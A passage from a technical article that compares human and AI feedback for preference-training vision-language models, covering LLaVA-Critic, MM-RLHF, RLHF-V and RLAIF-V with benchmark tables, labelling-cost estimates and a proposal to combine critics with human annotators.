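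The untrained judge also beat the human-trained reward model on four tests, which suggests that the quality of the underlying model mattered more than the source of the labels. Sun and colleagues built their 13B reward model in 2023 from a language model and image encoder of the same generation as LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-OneVision, released in 2024, is a much stronger VLM. With LLaVA-OneVision-72B as the policy, LLaVA-Critic-72B beat the human-trained reward model on all six tests, but it was more than five times as large.

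LLaVA-Critic was trained on both GPT labels and nearly all of the human comparisons used to train the competing reward model. The experiment therefore compares a newer model trained on both kinds of label with an older one trained on human labels alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the policy, using the same 9,400 prompts for both sources of feedback.

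| Test | Before training | Human-trained reward model | LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 63.7 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 54.2 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| WildVision-Bench | 20.4 | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| LiveBench | 45.6 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| MMHal-Bench | 1.94 | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| MME perception | 1510.7 | 1508.2 | 1500.4 |
| MME cognition | 348.2 | 360.2 | 350.7 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
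| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 33.0 | 34.2 |

The critic's advantage is much larger here, especially in open conversation. It also leads on MMBench and MMStar, whose multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so a grader's preferences can't explain the whole result. On MMBench, though, the critic leads only because the human-trained reward model lowered the score.

The human-trained reward model barely changed LLaVA-1.5 but raised LLaVA-OneVision's conversation scores considerably, possibly because LLaVA-OneVision's five samples contained better answers to choose from. All three judges produced large gains on LLaVA-OneVision, so it was a poor test for comparing them.

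### The case for a large human dataset

The human datasets in these comparisons are small and date from 2023. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected a larger one in *MM-RLHF*, with more than 120,000 human-ranked pairs for about 30,000 prompts. They grouped 10 million examples into 100 clusters by image similarity and sampled from each cluster to keep the set varied. The final set has 23,763 prompts about images, 4,235 about videos and 1,999 about safety.

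Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics over two months, then ranked them and explained the ranking. Eight specialists in vision-language models checked the work and sent poor labels back.

Annotators could also turn ties, which are usually left out of AI-labelled datasets, into preference pairs. If all the answers to a prompt were equally bad, they wrote a correct one as the chosen answer. If all were equally good, they added errors to one to make a rejected answer. Difficult prompts therefore stayed in the data even when no model had answered them correctly.

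Zhang and colleagues argue that people are still needed because good answers often differ only in small visual details. They report that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers, and that people handle ambiguous or incomplete questions better. But if human judgments define the right answer, part of the gap may reflect differences in taste. The finding also dates from early 2025, and GPT-5's better results on false statements in Multi-Crit suggest that newer critics have narrowed the gap without closing it.

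After training on the human data, LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved by 19.5% in conversation and by 60% in safety. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models on 27 benchmarks in ten areas and concluded that human preferences can improve a VLM broadly, beyond reducing hallucination. This makes it less likely that human feedback is narrow by nature. RLHF-V was narrow because its makers gave annotators one task and had a small budget.

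The 19.5% and 60% gains are measured against the same model before training, so they don't show that AI labels on the same answers would have done worse. The gains also depend partly on a new version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in reward. The human labels may also have helped less than they could have, because the labeled answers came from other models rather than the model being trained.

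### Who labels, whose answers, and how many

The direct comparisons differ in more than the labeller:

| Comparison | Same prompts? | Same answers? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V and RLHF-V data | Yes | No | People corrected answers, while the critic chose between them |
| VLFeedback and RLHF-V data | No | No | GPT-4V also judged helpfulness and ethics |
| LLaVA-Critic and LLaVA-RLHF's reward model | Yes | Only in the first round | The critic came from a newer model and had learned from human labels too |

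A cleaner experiment would have people and a critic label the same pairs of answers from one policy, using the same criteria. Researchers would then train two copies of the policy, each on the same number of labels, and have other people rate their answers. Lee and colleagues' 2023 study of text-only models came much closer to this design. People showed no significant preference between outputs from models trained with human feedback (RLHF) and AI feedback (RLAIF) for summarisation or helpful dialogue.

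For images, there is stronger evidence about whose answers to label than about whether people or AI should label them. The full RLHF-V method, in which people corrected Muffin's own answers, lowered Muffin's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 76%, from 50.5% to 12.2%. Four rounds of RLAIF-V, which uses AI feedback, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by 81%. The base models, sizes and methods differ, but human feedback no longer looks far behind AI feedback when the answers come from the model being trained.

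RLHF-V's data and method helped the original LLaVA much less than they helped Muffin. They cut LLaVA's hallucination rate by 5.9%. For Muffin, the preference stage alone cut it by 15% on MHumanEval, from 65.1% to 55.5%.

OmniLMM-12B allows a rough comparison of human and AI feedback on one base model. Before any preference training, 10.9% of the objects it mentioned on Object HalBench were not in the image. The rate was 4.5% for the version Yu and colleagues trained with the RLHF-V approach, which uses human feedback, and 2.9% for the version trained on its own feedback in RLAIF-V. These figures come from two papers, and the amounts of training data probably differed. Still, the gap between the two trained versions is far smaller than the one between 28.5% and 10.1%.

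Answers from other models can still be useful for training. In the MISP-DPO experiments described earlier, ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections slightly reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although older models had written the original answers. This suggests that models several years apart make some of the same errors.

The clearest advantage of AI feedback is the number of labels it can provide. Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on 10,000 human comparisons. At GPT-4V's price of $0.004 per prompt, the same amount would cover 750,000 prompts with four answers each, about nine times as many as in VLFeedback.

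MM-RLHF gives a closer comparison of the work involved, because its annotators scored up to four answers per question on the same three criteria as GPT-4V. They spent more than eight minutes on each question that called for a long answer about images. At $10 an hour, the rate Yu and colleagues paid annotators for their RefoMB benchmark, that is at least $1.33 per question, more than 300 times GPT-4V's price. The 9,575 questions of this kind would take about 1,280 hours and cost nearly $13,000 before any checking.

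However, cheaper labels don't necessarily make an improvement cheaper, because a model may need more of them. Li and colleagues saw little effect from VLFeedback until they used more than a fifth of it, while RLHF-V's hallucination rate fell quickly with a few hundred corrections. Computing can also cost more than labelling. RLAIF-V took 432 processor-hours, compared with less than eight for RLHF-V's training.

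If a processor costs $2 an hour and an annotator paid $10 an hour takes eight minutes per correction, RLAIF-V's computing would cost about $860 and RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections about $1,870. AI feedback is still cheaper on these assumptions, but by a factor of about two instead of several hundred. Its advantage grows when developers repeat the process for a new model, because they can rerun the same critic without hiring annotators.

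### Using both kinds of feedback

Yu and colleagues found that adding RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs to the RLAIF-V data further reduced the model's hallucinations on Object HalBench. Replacing the policy's own chosen answers with human-corrected ones, however, had made the results worse. Adding the human-corrected pairs keeps the on-policy pairs and may cover errors that the critic misses or that appear in all the policy's samples.

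However, the benefit may not depend on human judgement, because adding the HA-DPO pairs, which GPT-4 had corrected, also reduced hallucination. Both additions brought more data and different kinds of error, so a fair test would compare each with the same number of extra RLAIF-V pairs. In Lee and colleagues' text experiments, mixing human and AI labels gave no gain over human labels alone.

MM-RLHF uses both people and AI for each label. Human annotators chose the better answer and wrote short, accurate reasons, but training a reward model to reproduce those reasons brought no significant improvement. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each reason without adding new claims, and trained the reward model to write this longer critique before giving a score. The resulting 7B model outperformed several 72B models on reward benchmarks.

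Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators could next work alongside this reward model to lower the cost of labelling. One way to divide the work would be for a critic to label every pair in both orders, and for people to label only the pairs where the critic's choice changes with the order. Suppose this happens on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the critic is right on 82.5% of the rest, as in the audit example earlier. If people are right on 86% of the pairs they receive, overall accuracy is 83.2%, compared with 76% for the critic alone. At $0.30 per comparison, the human labels cost $600, instead of $3,000 for all 10,000 pairs. The real gain in accuracy would probably be smaller, because pairs that the critic labels inconsistently may also be harder for people.

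This arrangement can't catch mistakes the critic makes in both orders, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs where its verdict stays the same.

### Where people are still needed

Even with a more capable critic, someone has to decide what counts as a better answer, including how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness. A museum that wants lively descriptions and a service for blind users may reasonably prefer different answers, so the people responsible for the product should write the criteria and test them on real examples before a critic labels thousands of pairs.

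People are also useful when all of the policy's answers are wrong. If a clock shows 15:26 and the policy answers 11:50 and 11:20, a critic that chooses between them can't teach the policy the correct time. A stronger AI model can write the correction if it reads the clock accurately, but otherwise a person has to. A few hundred human corrections aimed at recurring errors will probably help more than the same number of ordinary comparisons.

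People must also provide the independent labels used to audit a critic and the blind ratings used in the final test. A few hundred of each are affordable even when human labels for the whole training set are not.

In specialist fields, who gives the human feedback matters as much as whether the feedback comes from people or AI. A crowdworker can see that a photograph has no cup of tea, but can't reliably tell whether a description of an X-ray is right. None of the three direct comparisons included a test on medical images. VLFeedback includes medical prompts, but the general check of GPT-4V against people covered too few pairs to establish its accuracy on medicine. The general-purpose critics discussed earlier were also wrong on more than a quarter of the specialist-knowledge questions in Multimodal RewardBench. A developer of a medical VLM should therefore have clinicians label the audit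 set and judge the final model, even if a critic supplies most of the training pairs.
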